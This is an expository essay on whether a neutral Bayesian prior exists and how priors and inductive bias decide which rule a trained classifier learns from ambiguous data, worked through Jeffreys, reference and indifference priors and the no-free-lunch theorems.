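# Is There a Neutral Prior, and What Does the Answer Imply for How Trained AI Systems Generalize?

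## What is a prior, and what would make one neutral?

A prior, short for prior probability distribution, is the set of weights that a learner gives to competing hypotheses before it sees the data. In Bayesian statistics, these weights express degrees of confidence, and a single rule governs how evidence changes them. Statisticians and philosophers have argued for about two centuries over where the starting weights should come from. Some accept any weights that are consistent with one another, while others have looked for a neutral prior, one that favours no hypothesis except for reasons every learner must accept. The dispute also bears on machine learning, because the examples a program learns from usually fit many rules, and the program ends up with one of them.

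### Bayes' rule

A hypothesis is a claim about how the data arise. Its likelihood is the probability that the observed data would have if the hypothesis were true. The prior is the weight of the hypothesis before the data come in, and the posterior is its weight afterwards. Bayes' rule connects them:

P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) / P(D)

Here H is the hypothesis and D the data. P(H) is the prior, P(D | H) the likelihood and P(H | D) the posterior. P(D) is the sum of likelihood times prior over all the hypotheses under consideration, and dividing by it makes the posteriors add up to one.

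The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* uses the example of a blood test for HIV that comes out positive for 99% of infected people and 5% of uninfected people. Suppose a patient comes from a population in which 1% of people are infected, so that the prior probability of infection is 1%. Of 10,000 such people, 100 have the virus, and 99 of those test positive. Of the other 9,900, 495 also test positive. A patient who tests positive therefore has a 99 in 594 chance of being infected, or one in six. If the prior were 50%, the same result on the same test would mean a chance of about 95%.

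In this case the prior is a matter of fact, since somebody can count infections. For a hypothesis about a law of nature, or about the rule behind a set of labelled photographs, there is no population to count. Some people think likelihoods look public and priors look private because likelihoods have a clear meaning as frequencies and priors usually do not. The physicist Edwin Jaynes doubted that explanation in *Prior Probabilities* (1968), because scientists hardly ever check likelihoods against frequencies either. He suggested that the difference might be that everyone accepted a theory for calculating likelihoods, while no theory for priors was universally accepted yet.

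### Two rules that fit equally well

Bayes' rule has a second form that is easier to use when only two hypotheses are in play. Dividing the rule for one hypothesis by the rule for the other cancels P(D) and leaves

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio is the probability of the data under the first hypothesis divided by their probability under the second. For the blood test the prior odds of infection are 1 to 99 and the ratio is 0.99/0.05, or 19.8, which gives posterior odds of 1 to 5, the same one in six as before. A second positive test, if its errors are independent of the first, multiplies the odds by 19.8 again and brings them to about 4 to 1 in favour of infection. Two results have turned a hypothesis that began at 1% into one that stands at about 80%.

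Many practitioners worry little about priors because enough evidence can outweigh almost any starting odds. Each new observation multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by a likelihood ratio, and if the ratios keep favoring the same hypothesis, it eventually becomes the more probable one. But if both hypotheses predict the observations equally well, every ratio is one and the odds stay where the prior set them.

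An image classifier is a program that learns from labelled photographs to identify what a new photograph shows. Suppose a developer trains one on thousands of pictures labelled "cow" and thousands labelled "no cow". All the cows stand on grass, and the other pictures show streets and rooms with no grass. At least two rules would label every one of these photographs correctly. One labels a picture "cow" if it contains an animal of a certain shape, and the other does so if it contains grass. Training data are ambiguous when two or more rules fit them but give different answers on new cases.

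If each rule allows for a 1% chance that the person doing the labelling made a mistake, every training photograph's label has probability 0.99 under both the animal rule and the grass rule. The likelihood ratio in the odds form is then exactly one, so a learner that began with odds of 3 to 1 in favour of grass keeps those odds however many photographs it sees. The rules need not predict the labels with certainty, as long as they give them the same probabilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, the essence of Bayesian updating is that evidence should not change the ratio between the probabilities of two possibilities that accommodate it equally well.

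More data will settle the matter only if they are of a different kind. One photograph of a cow on tarmac, labelled "cow", has probability 0.99 under the animal rule and 0.01 under the grass rule, so it moves the odds from 3 to 1 for grass to 33 to 1 for the animal. Other rules remain possible even then. The rule "an animal of this shape, or grass, or both" also fits that photograph, and only a photograph of an empty meadow, labelled "no cow", would count against it.

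It matters which rule the classifier has learned if a vehicle relies on it to brake for cattle. With the grass rule, the vehicle would fail to brake for a cow in the middle of the road and would brake for grass at the roadside. Ordinary testing would not reveal this. Developers usually score a classifier on photographs held back from training, but the cows in those photographs also stand on grass, so both rules score equally well.

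Bayesians answer the charge that priors are arbitrary with theorems on the merging of opinions. These show that, under certain conditions, two people with different priors must each be certain that their views will converge as shared evidence accumulates. Critics reply, according to the same encyclopedia entry, that convergence may take too long. With ambiguous data, it does not happen at all. Two learners who start with odds of 3 to 1 and 1 to 3 between two rules will keep those odds if every observation fits both rules equally well.

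### Learning methods without an explicit prior

Most machine learning programs have no explicit prior and do not compute a posterior. They take in examples and return a rule, so choosing a prior may seem to be a problem only for Bayesians.

A learning program has to return a rule even when several rules fit its examples. If a rule about grass and a rule about the animal both fit, and the program returns the one about grass, some feature of the method decided between them. Researchers call such a feature an inductive bias. Gordon and desJardins, in a survey of how learning systems select their biases, quote the computer scientist Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition: "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from agreement with the examples. "Bias" is not a criticism here. It includes the range of rules a program can represent, the order in which it tries them, and the point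 at which it stops searching.

Could a program avoid bias by declining to answer whenever the rules that fit disagree? Only at the price of never answering. If the program considers every possible way of labelling pictures, then for any new picture there is a rule that fits all the examples and says "cow", and another that fits them all and says "no cow". To answer at all it must leave some rules out or rank them, which is to have a bias. (The no-free-lunch theorems are a formal relative of this argument.)

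For some methods the correspondence with a prior is exact. A common technique called regularization fits a model by minimizing the error on the examples plus a penalty for large weights, the weights being the adjustable numbers inside the model. Take a single weight w and a penalty of λw², where λ sets how heavily the penalty counts, and let the error be the negative logarithm of the likelihood. Minimizing

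−log P(D | w) + λw²

picks out the same w as maximizing P(D | w) × exp(−λw²). That is likelihood times prior, with a bell-shaped prior centred on zero. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) accordingly describes regularization terms as implicit priors. Setting λ to zero does not remove the prior. It replaces the bell with a flat line, which is also a prior, and one that treats a weight of a million as no less plausible than a weight of one.

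In other cases the correspondence is looser. A method that always returns a single rule shows only which rule it ranked first, not by how much, so many different priors would describe it equally well. A method with a random element, such as a random starting point, returns different rules on different runs, and the share of runs that end in each rule can serve as that rule's posterior probability. In this sense, a method without an explicit prior has one in effect. This describes how the method behaves and does not mean that the program applies Bayes' rule internally.

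### Four senses of "neutral"

If the prior decides between rules that fit equally well, it matters whether some prior is the right one to start from. Subjective Bayesians deny that any single prior is. They require a prior to be coherent, which means at least that the weights are not negative and add up properly, and leave the rest to the individual. This is a weak requirement, since a person who has seen a hundred ravens, all black, may coherently become more or less confident that the next will be black, depending on the prior. Objective Bayesians add a requirement that the encyclopedia describes as freedom from bias, but they have meant at least four different things by it. In a review of the field, *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules*, Kass and Wasserman (1996) take it for granted that nobody can give "noninformative" a unique meaning.

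The oldest proposal for a neutral prior is to give hypotheses equal probability when there is no reason to think one more probable than another. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked this way, and the idea is called the principle of insufficient reason, or the principle of indifference. Maximum entropy, the method Jaynes championed, extends it to a learner who knows something but not much. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and the method selects the most spread-out distribution that agrees with what the learner knows. If the learner knows nothing beyond a finite list of possibilities, each possibility again gets equal probability.

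Another idea is that a neutral prior should lead to the same conclusions however the problem is described. If one statistician records the size of a cube by the length of its side and another by its volume, they should reach the same conclusions because they are describing the same cube. This choice of description is called a parameterization, and in 1946 the British geophysicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a rule that gives matching priors whichever one the statistician picks. Jaynes started from a similar principle, that two problems with the same prior information should receive the same prior probabilities. He conceded that maximum entropy alone fails this test for continuous quantities, and he added a method for finding the changes of description that leave a problem essentially the same.

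Neutrality can also mean having the least possible influence on the conclusion, which is the aim of the reference priors José Bernardo introduced in 1979. *Reference Analysis* (Bernardo, 2005) describes a reference prior as one that should have a minimal effect on the posterior for a stated quantity, compared with other candidate priors and given a stated model of how the data arise. Bernardo borrows a comparison with jury selection, in which a court picks jurors with no connection to the case so that the testimony will outweigh their earlier opinions. He does not claim that such a prior represents ignorance. In the dialogue *Non-informative priors do not exist* (Bernardo, 1997), he answered that any prior reflects some form of knowledge, and that the useful question is which kind of prior knowledge would let the data dominate.

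The last idea is independence from any particular language or machine. It matters most for simplicity priors, which give more weight to hypotheses with shorter descriptions. In the 1960s the American researcher Ray Solomonoff proposed measuring a description by the length of a computer program, in the hope of covering every hypothesis that a computer can express. But program length depends on the programming language, and a hypothesis that is short in one language may be long in another. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had run into a version of the same difficulty. He gave equal weight to sentences that differ only by a swap of names, and the most common complaint against his approach is that the probabilities depend too much on the choice of language. Independence from language is a stronger demand than the one Jeffreys set out to meet. His rule deals with different labels for the hypotheses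 in a given statistical model, whereas a change of programming language can change the simplicity ranking of all hypotheses.

These aims can conflict. Suppose a geneticist wants to know which of a million genes influence a disease, and gives equal weight to every possible set of genes. Most of these sets contain about half the genes, so the equal weights imply a probability of about 95% that between 499,000 and 501,000 genes influence the disease, as Berger, García-Donato and Pericchi (2026) point out in *On Model Prior Probabilities in Variable Selection*. A prior that is neutral in the first sense therefore implies a very definite opinion that few geneticists would hold.

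The third sense has a difficulty with ambiguous data. A reference prior is designed to let the data dominate, and it is defined by how much information repeated observations could provide about the quantity of interest. If that quantity is which of the two rules is correct, and every observation the model allows fits both, then repeated observations provide no information about it, whatever the prior. The criterion therefore cannot choose among priors. For the photographs of cows on grass, the prior's influence cannot be minimized, because the odds between the two rules come entirely from the prior.

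Those who favour objective priors also disagree about how much to claim for them. The American statistician James Berger, a leading advocate, distinguishes four positions. The most ambitious is that statistics should seek one fully coherent objective method for learning from data. The second is that it should seek the best prior for a well-defined situation. The third treats objective priors as a convention for use where people require objectivity, and the weakest treats them as a collection of useful tools. In *The Case for Objective Bayesian Analysis*, Berger (2004) judges the first goal unattainable and the second often attainable, and expects that convention is often the best one can hope for when choosing between models.

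Berger names Jeffreys as an example of the most ambitious position, but that fits the early Jeffreys better than the later one. In 1931 Jeffreys wrote that a body of data gives a proposition exactly one probability, and that anyone who assigns another is wrong. By 1955, as Kass and Wasserman document, he was content to let international agreement settle the choice among equally good methods, as it settles units of measurement. Such an agreement can work for scientists who need to compare results. It is less help to the developer of the cow classifier, who needs the program to recognise a cow on a road, because a prior that everyone has agreed to use may still favour classifying by grass.

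## Is it neutral to treat all possibilities as equally likely?

The simplest candidate for a neutral prior is Laplace's, which gives alternatives equal probability when nothing a person knows favours one over another. The economist John Maynard Keynes gave this rule its modern name, the principle of indifference.

There is a good argument for the principle. *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic* (Huemer, 2009) takes a probability to measure how much reason a person has to believe something. Someone with no more reason to believe A than B, or B than A, seems to have equal reason to believe each. The principle has also worked in practice. *The Well-Posed Problem* (Jaynes, 1973) points out that James Clerk Maxwell predicted the viscosity of gases by deciding which cases were equally possible, and that card players bet money on calculations that treat every deal as equally likely.

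The number of possibilities depends on how we divide them up, so treating them as equally likely can give different answers. In one of Huemer's examples, a stranger has a playing card in his pocket. If each of the 52 cards is equally likely, the chance that it is the four of clubs is 1/52. But we could also divide the possibilities into a three, a four or something else, which gives a four a chance of 1/3. If we then divide the fours into clubs and non-clubs, the four of clubs has a chance of 1/6. Most people would reject the second calculation as contrived, but with continuous quantities it is often much harder to say which division is natural.

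### The cube factory

The best-known example comes from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's book *Laws and Symmetry* (1989). Suppose we know only that a factory produces cubes with sides between 0 and 1 foot long, and we want the probability that a cube's side is half a foot or less. Treating every length as equally likely gives 1/2. But the faces have areas between 0 and 1 square foot, and a half-foot side makes a face of 1/4 square foot, so treating every area as equally likely gives 1/4. Volumes run from 0 to 1 cubic foot, and a half-foot cube has a volume of 1/8 cubic foot, so treating every volume as equally likely gives 1/8.

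These answers conflict because a distribution that is flat over one quantity is not flat over its square or its cube. If the side is uniformly distributed, the volume v has the probability density

p(v) = 1 / (3v^(2/3))

which rises steeply towards zero and puts half of the probability on the smallest eighth of the volumes. A customer with no opinion about the side therefore has a strong opinion about the volume. (Jeffreys designed his rule, the subject of the next section, to avoid this dependence on the choice of quantity.)

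Keynes hoped to apply the principle to continuous quantities without conflict by dividing their range into a finite number of equal intervals. In *Mr Keynes on Probability*, Ramsey (1922) objected that the conflict returns. If a substance's density lies between 1 and 3, halving this range makes the density equally likely to be above or below 2. Its specific volume, which is one divided by the density, lies between 1/3 and 1. Halving that range puts the boundary at 2/3, or a density of 1.5, so the density is equally likely to be above or below 1.5. Both results can hold only if the density has no chance of lying between 1.5 and 2, which nobody has any reason to believe. Van Fraassen considered it settled that neither indifference nor any other logical ground fixes a unique probability.

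### Bertrand's chords

In 1889 the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published a problem that has become the standard test for attempts to rescue the principle. The problem is to find the probability that a chord drawn at random in a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle.

Suppose one end of the chord is at a corner of the triangle and every direction is equally likely. The chord is longer than a side if it passes between the two sides that meet at that corner. These directions cover 60 of the 180 possible degrees, so the answer is 1/3. Suppose instead that every distance between the chord and the centre is equally likely. The chord is longer than a side if that distance is less than half the radius, so the answer is 1/2. Or suppose the chord's midpoint is equally likely to be anywhere inside the circle. The chord is longer than a side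 if its midpoint is inside a smaller circle with the same centre and half the radius. The smaller circle has a quarter of the area, so the answer is 1/4.

Most writers concluded that "at random" was too vague for the problem to have an answer. Jaynes disagreed. He thought it legitimate to be indifferent between problems, but dangerous to be indifferent between events, because intuition about which events are alike is unreliable. Bertrand did not state the size, position or orientation of the circle, so if his problem has a definite answer, the answer cannot depend on them.

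Jaynes pictured long straws falling onto a circle of radius R and worked out where the midpoints of the chords would lie. Turning the circle must make no difference, so only the distance r from the centre matters. Enlarging or shrinking the circle must make no difference either, and this leaves only distributions of the form

P(midpoint within r of the centre) = (r/R)^q

where q is some positive number. A chord is longer than the triangle's side when its midpoint lies within R/2 of the centre, which has probability (1/2)^q. The distribution behind the answer 1/2 has q = 1 and the one behind 1/4 has q = 2, while the one behind 1/3 does not have this form at all. Finally, moving the circle slightly must make no difference, and only q = 1 satisfies that condition. The answer is 1/2.

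Jaynes and a colleague, Charles Tyler, tested this by tossing broom straws from a standing position onto a five-inch circle on the floor. The 128 successful tosses fitted the predicted distribution very closely. Jaynes explained that any other distribution would look different if the circle were moved slightly, and that a person who cannot be sure of hitting the circle lacks the skill to produce such differences.

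Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, shows that the same symmetries can lead to all three of Bertrand's answers. In one procedure, a person throws darts, each with a straw that turns freely around it. When a dart lands inside the circle, the person turns the straw until the dart marks the midpoint of a chord. If the circle moves a little, the dart stays put and becomes the midpoint of a different chord. Requiring that moving the circle make no difference now gives q = 2 and the answer 1/4. To get 1/3, a person stands at the centre, spins a pointer, walks to the edge in the direction it shows, and spins again to choose the direction of the chord. Drory argues that Jaynes's experiment with straws did not confirm an independent argument from symmetry, because Jaynes already had straws in mind when he turned the symmetries into equations.

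This objection limits Jaynes's result without overturning it. If somebody tosses straws without much skill, 1/2 is the right answer, and it is impressive that he found it without counting any straws. But he needed to know that the chords came from tossed straws. Jaynes also admitted that he could not solve another old puzzle, which is to find the chance that a mixture of wine and water is at least three-quarters wine, given that it is at least half wine. Treating all proportions of wine as equally likely gives 1/2, and treating all ratios of water to wine as equally likely gives 1/3. He suspected that the puzzle is so underspecified that no distribution could satisfy all the symmetries.

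### Starting from what explains the rest

Huemer proposes choosing between descriptions by asking which one explains the other. Under his "Explanatory Priority Proviso", equal weights belong at the most basic level of explanation, where causes are more basic than their effects and parts are more basic than wholes. Suppose someone draws a marble that is red, blue or green, then sets a lamp to on if the marble is red and off otherwise. Weighting the lamp's two states equally gives a 1/2 chance that it is on, while weighting the three colours equally gives 1/3. The colour determines the lamp's state, so 1/3 is the better answer.

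The proviso also settles some cases that look like the cube factory. If a driver covers 100 miles in between one and two hours, the chance that the trip took at most an hour and a half is 1/2 if every duration is equally likely, and 2/3 if every average speed is. Speed determines duration, so Huemer chooses 2/3. Smithson, in *The Principle of Indifference and Inductive Skepticism*, does not find it obvious how the proviso would apply to the cubes themselves. Length determines volume if the factory cuts its cubes with an adjustable blade, but volume determines length if it pours measured amounts of metal into moulds, and the customer does not know which method the factory uses.

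Huemer's larger aim was to justify learning from experience. Suppose a process produces either A or B on each trial and has produced A on all i trials so far. If every sequence of outcomes is equally likely, the next outcome is still A with probability 1/2, because as many sequences continue with B as with A. Now suppose instead that the process has a fixed chance c of producing A, and that every value of c between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The probability of i A's in a row is then the average of c^i, which is 1/(i + 1), and so

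P(next is A | i A's so far) = [1/(i + 2)] / [1/(i + 1)] = (i + 1)/(i + 2)

If every possible chance of A is equally likely at the start, then after 98 A's in a row the next outcome is A with probability 99%. Huemer prefers this prior because the chance explains the outcomes. He acknowledges that this assumes that laws of nature govern events. On the rival view, associated with David Hume, laws only summarize events, so the equal weights belong on the sequences of outcomes, and past outcomes don't change the probability of the next one. Which prior counts as neutral therefore depends on a dispute in metaphysics.

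Smithson objects that the chance of an A need not stay fixed. Huemer had tried to meet this worry by giving a fixed chance only a small prior probability and showing that a long run of A's would still favour it. But the alternative in his calculation treated every trial like the toss of a fair coin, which makes a long run of A's extremely improbable. Smithson's alternative is a chance that stays fixed up to the present and drops to zero from the next trial on. It fits the past as well as a chance that never changes, so past trials don't change the odds between the two, just as with the animal rule and the grass rule. If the two start out equally probable, the probability of another A approaches 1/2 as the run gets longer. And if every way in which the chance might vary over time is equally likely, Smithson argues, past trials provide no guidance about the next one.

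### Keeping a set of priors

A learner who cannot choose between length, area and volume could keep all three priors. The chance that a cube's side is at most half a foot then ranges from 1/8 to 1/2. The learner updates each prior separately by Bayes' rule and relies only on conclusions that all three support.

If a learner gives the same range of probabilities to any alternatives it has no reason to choose between, that range can be forced to run from 0 to 1. Suppose a cube's side is at most one foot. Call the cube short if its side is at most half a foot and long otherwise, and let the probability that it is short range from x to y. The learner has no reason to favor either half of the range of lengths, so the probability that the cube is long also ranges from x to y. Now divide the range of volumes into eight equal intervals. The learner has no reason to favor any of these either, so all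 eight have the same range of probabilities. The lowest interval contains exactly the short cubes, so that range is x to y. The other seven together contain all the long cubes, so the probability of a long cube is at least 7x. But its lowest value is x, so x must be zero. And if a long cube can have probability zero, a short one can have probability one, so y must be one.

A learner with such a range learns very little. Suppose some evidence is 20 times as probable under one hypothesis as under another. For every prior in the range, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds in favor of the first hypothesis by 20. If the range contains every prior strictly between 0 and 1, it contains all positive odds. Multiplying them all by 20 gives the same set of odds, so the range doesn't change.

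Leaving out extreme priors solves this problem. If the probabilities in the set run from 1% to 99%, the same evidence raises them to between about 17% and 99.95%. But then somebody has to choose the 1%, and the set no longer treats every description alike. A learner using this set still makes no progress with ambiguous data, because such data leave the odds in every prior unchanged.

### Equal weight on every function

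Treating all possibilities as equally likely causes problems even without continuous quantities. If a learner is looking for a rule that connects a finite number of inputs with a finite number of outputs, it has a finite list of functions to consider and can give each the same weight without choosing a scale. This prior is well defined, but a learner who starts from it can never draw any conclusion about an input it has not seen.

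Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, prove this by counting. With n inputs and k possible outputs there are k^n functions, since each input can have any of the k outputs. Once the learner has seen the correct outputs for m inputs, the functions that agree with them can still do anything on the other n − m inputs, so k^(n−m) functions remain. Now pick one unseen input and one output for it. That leaves n − m − 1 inputs free, so k^(n−m−1) of the remaining functions give the chosen output. Its probability is

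k^(n−m−1) / k^(n−m) = 1/k

which is what it was before the learner saw any data. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes the same point with ravens. If 100 ravens out of 1,000 have turned out to be black, and every way of colouring the ravens black or white is equally likely, the chance that the other 900 are all black is one in 2^900.

Ebtekar and colleagues give an example with the whole numbers from 0 to 18, using arithmetic that wraps around after 18 as a clock does after 12. An unknown function f takes each of these numbers to one of them, and the learner observes that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. What is f(0)? There are 19^16 functions that fit, about 288 quintillion, and each of the 19 possible answers has 19^15 of them behind it. Most people would guess f₁(x) = x, which predicts 0. But the function

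f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11)

also fits, because the product is zero at all three observed points, and it predicts 9.

Family size gives no reason to prefer f₁ to f₂. Statistical theory gives reasons to trust a rule from a small family if it fits the data, and f₁ is one of only 19², or 361, functions of the form ax + b. But f₂ is also one of 361 functions, those of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b, and each family contains exactly one function that fits the observations. The second family looks rigged, since its first two terms come from f₂, but we can't tell that by counting. A general preference for polynomials of low degree does not help much either. It would fail badly on the function that rounds every number down to a multiple of ten, which most people would also call simple.

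(Some arguments about advanced AI apply indifference to the goals that a system might acquire, and a later section examines them.)

Ebtekar and colleagues show that the counting argument also applies to the usual defence of preferring functions like f₁, which is that this preference has worked before. Suppose a learner has solved a thousand problems, finding the whole correct function each time, and every function had the form ax + b. The series of problems is itself a function that maps each problem's number to the correct function for that problem. If every such series is equally likely, the next problem is no more likely to have a solution of the form ax + b than the first one was. A learner therefore also needs a bias to learn from past problems which functions to prefer.

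Evolution has produced good learners from ancestors that knew almost nothing, but in a toy model from the same paper, natural selection does exactly what Bayes' rule does to a uniform prior. Each creature in an infinite population carries one function from the numbers 0 to 18 to the same numbers, and the population starts with all such functions in equal proportions. Every day brings a number x, and a creature survives if its function returns x when given x. After days with the numbers 4, 8 and 11, all the survivors give the right answer for those three. If the fourth day brings 0, one survivor in 19 gets through it, the same share as on the first day.

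Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that real evolution did better because its starting population was not uniform. Molecules can arrange themselves into simple computing machines, so functions that simple circuits can compute were more common from the beginning. The researchers propose a prior that favours short programs, with length measured relative to the information a learner already has (its "information vantage point").

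### The no-free-lunch theorems

Computer scientists call results of this kind no-free-lunch theorems. David Wolpert published the most famous ones in the 1990s. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates them with a person who eats oatmeal on three mornings and uses the earlier mornings to predict whether it will be tasty each time. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible methods of prediction. Each method is right on all three mornings in one history, on two mornings in three histories, on one morning in three histories, and on no mornings in one history. So, averaged over the eight histories, a method that expects the past to continue does no better than one that expects the opposite.

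Wolpert proved a similar result for programs that learn to classify from labelled examples. He counted only errors on inputs outside the training set and averaged uniformly over all the ways labels might depend on inputs. With two labels, every learning algorithm then has an expected error of 1/2. He concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Cross-validation, the standard practice of choosing the method that does best on examples held back from training, would have no more formal justification than choosing the method that does worst on them.

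This conclusion depends on the uniform average. Critics replied in 1995 that learning is impossible if every labelling of the unseen cases is equally likely, so it is unsurprising that no algorithm succeeds. Wolpert answered that anyone who prefers another distribution has to justify it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think his critics were wrong to accept that burden, because Wolpert never justified the uniform distribution on which his own claim rests. A weaker result holds without assuming a uniform distribution. Any algorithm that uses only data does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well.

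Sterkenburg and Grünwald add that many standard algorithms take in more than data. They also need a model, which in the simplest case is a set of candidate rules that the user supplies. An algorithm called empirical risk minimization picks the rule in this set that makes the fewest errors on the training examples. Suppose the set contains N rules and the user has n examples, drawn independently from the same source as the new cases. The algorithm's expected error rate then exceeds that of the best rule in the set by at most

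√(ln N / 2n)

With 361 rules and 1,000 examples, this is about 0.05, or five extra mistakes in every hundred cases. The bound holds whatever the source is like. If an algorithm picked the rule with the most training errors, its error rate would approach that of the worst rule in the set, so minimizing errors is in a clear sense the better method. The guarantee still holds in Wolpert's average world, but it is of little use because even the best rule in a small set is wrong about half the time.

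The guarantee does not help the user choose a set of rules. It depends on how many rules the set contains, not which ones, so the family of f₁ and the family of f₂ would get the same guarantee. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept this, and hold that the question of how to justify a model leads back to the philosophical problem of induction. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, by Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), likewise leaves the user to judge, from what they know about the subject, whether a set contains a good rule.

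The guarantee also covers only new cases from the same source as the training examples, so for the cow classifier it holds whether the program returns the animal rule or the grass rule. For neural networks, bounds of this kind usually guarantee nothing useful even on those cases because, as Sterkenburg and colleagues explain, a modern network can represent so many functions. Yet such networks often predict well. Choosing a network therefore rules out very little, so something other than the range of functions it can represent must mostly determine which of the fitting rules it learns.

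## Do Jeffreys, reference and maximum entropy priors solve the problem?

The cube factory example showed that giving possibilities equal weights produces different priors depending on how someone describes those possibilities. In the twentieth century Jeffreys, Jaynes, Bernardo and others devised rules for calculating a prior from a fuller statement of the problem. Two people who apply the same rule to the same statement get the same prior, which removes one kind of arbitrariness. Whether that prior is neutral depends on what the statement has to include.

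### Jeffreys's rule

Jeffreys derived the prior from the statistical model, which gives the data x a probability p(x | θ) for each value of an unknown parameter θ. At some values of θ a small change makes a large difference to the data one would expect, and at others it makes hardly any. Fisher information, named after the British statistician Ronald Fisher, measures this sensitivity:

I(θ) = average of [d log p(x | θ) / dθ]²

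The average runs over all the data that the model could produce with that value of θ. Jeffreys's general rule of 1946 makes the prior proportional to the square root of the Fisher information:

p(θ) ∝ √I(θ)

With several parameters, the Fisher information is a matrix with an entry for each pair of parameters, and Jeffreys' rule makes the prior proportional to the square root of the matrix's determinant.

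Now suppose another statistician describes the same model with φ, a function of θ. By the chain rule, the derivative of log p with respect to φ is its derivative with respect to θ times dθ/dφ. Squaring, averaging and taking the square root gives

√I(φ) = √I(θ) × |dθ/dφ|

Rewriting any probability density in terms of φ multiplies it by this same factor, |dθ/dφ|. The two statisticians therefore assign the same probabilities, although they applied the rule to different quantities. The determinant behaves the same way when there are several parameters.

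The drawback is that the prior now depends on how the customer will collect the data. If the customer uses a ruler whose error is the same for every cube, Jeffreys' rule gives a flat prior over length. If the customer instead measures how much water each cube displaces, again with a constant error, the rule gives a flat prior over volume.

### Three heads in a row

Suppose a coin lands heads with an unknown chance θ. The logarithm of the probability is log θ for heads and log(1 − θ) for tails, with derivatives 1/θ and −1/(1 − θ). For one toss, then,

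I(θ) = θ × 1/θ² + (1 − θ) × 1/(1 − θ)² = 1/(θ(1 − θ))

and the Jeffreys prior is proportional to 1/√(θ(1 − θ)). It puts more weight near 0 and 1 than in the middle. A coin with a 2% chance of heads produces twice as many heads as one with a 1% chance, whereas nobody could easily tell 50% from 51%. The prior probability that θ is below 10% is about 20%, compared with 10% under a uniform prior.

For a whole family of priors there is a simple formula for the next toss. If the prior is proportional to θ^(a−1) × (1 − θ)^(b−1), then after h heads and t tails

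P(next is heads) = (h + a) / (h + t + a + b)

A Beta(*a*, *b*) prior has the same effect as adding *a* imaginary heads and *b* imaginary tails to the data. A uniform prior has *a* = *b* = 1, so after three heads in three tosses the chance of another head is 4/5, or 0.80. The Jeffreys prior has *a* = *b* = 1/2, which gives 3.5/4, or 0.875.

A gambler might think in odds and treat all values of log(θ/(1 − θ)) as equally likely. This corresponds to a = b = 0, and the formula then gives 3/3, which is certainty that the next toss will be heads. This answer is a limit, because the prior has infinite total weight and, as Bernardo points out, so does the posterior until the coin has shown both a head and a tail. If the gambler rules out odds beyond a million to one either way, the probability of heads is about 0.973. With a bound of a trillion to one it is about 0.987, and it approaches 1 as the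 bound increases.

With plenty of data, the choice of prior hardly matters. After 300 heads in 400 tosses, all three priors give a probability of another head within about a tenth of a percentage point of 75%.

### The same tosses from a different plan

The experimenter in this example planned to toss the coin three times. Suppose instead that the plan was to keep tossing until the third head, and that this happened to take three tosses. The tosses are the same, and so is their likelihood, θ³. But Fisher information is an average over everything the experiment might have produced, and this experiment might have gone on much longer. It takes 3/θ tosses on average, each contributing 1/(θ(1 − θ)), so

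I(θ) = 3 / (θ²(1 − θ))

The Jeffreys prior is now proportional to 1/(θ√(1 − θ)), so a = 0 and b = 1/2. The chance of another head is 3/3.5, or 0.857, down from 0.875.

Many Bayesians accept the likelihood principle, which says that two experiments should lead to the same conclusion about θ if their results have proportional likelihoods. Jeffreys's rule violates it. Kass and Wasserman add that the order of the experiments can also matter. If a statistician tosses a coin three times, then tosses it until it next lands heads, and all four tosses land heads, using the Jeffreys prior for the first experiment and updating on all the data gives a 0.90 chance of another head. If the statistician instead starts by tossing until the first head and uses the Jeffreys prior for that experiment, the same four heads give 0.889.

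Treating the plan as evidence about the coin does not justify the rule, because people who wait for a third head presumably expect heads to turn up, and the rule moves the prior towards coins that rarely land heads. Bernardo offers a better defence. He agrees that a person's genuine beliefs about a coin should not depend on the design of an experiment, but argues that a prior scientists adopt by agreement for analysing that experiment may depend on the design, because it describes a lack of information relative to what the experiment could provide. This defence gives up the idea that the prior describes what somebody knows about the coin.

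### Too many parameters

Jeffreys did not always follow his general rule. For normally distributed measurements with unknown mean μ and standard deviation σ, the rule gives a prior proportional to 1/σ². He rejected this because the rule doesn't account for the number of means being estimated when several groups have different means but share a standard deviation. Given the same group average and the same estimate of the spread from 30 observations, the uncertainty about that group's mean would be the same whether the experimenter had estimated one mean or ten. It should be greater with ten, because estimating more means leaves less information about the spread. Jeffreys instead applied the rule separately to the mean and the standard deviation, which gives a prior proportional to 1/σ.

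When there are many parameters, the prior from Jeffreys's rule can outweigh the data. *Overall Objective Priors* (Berger, Bernardo and Sun, 2015) considers a population divided into 1,000 categories in unknown proportions. Of three observations, two fall in one category and one in another. Jeffreys's rule adds half an imaginary observation to each category, or 500 in all, so the two categories that contain all the real observations have a combined expected share of only 4/503, or about 0.8%. A uniform prior adds a whole imaginary observation to each category and does even worse. Berger and colleagues know of no case with several parameters in which they would recommend the Jeffreys prior.

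### Reference priors

Bernardo's reference priors are meant to give the data as much influence as possible. Given a candidate prior and an experiment, Bayes' rule gives a posterior for each possible outcome. The average of log(posterior/prior) under that posterior measures how much the learner would learn from the outcome, and averaging this over all the outcomes gives the expected information. A learner with a vague prior can expect to learn more than one with a sharp prior.

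The prior that maximizes the expected information from a single run of an experiment can be absurd. For one toss of a coin, it puts half its weight on a coin that always lands heads and half on a coin that always lands tails, because the toss then reveals which coin it is. Bernardo instead imagines repeating the experiment k times, with k growing without limit. The repetitions would eventually reveal θ, so the expected information comes to measure everything the learner did not know about θ at the start. He calls this the missing information, and the reference prior maximizes it.

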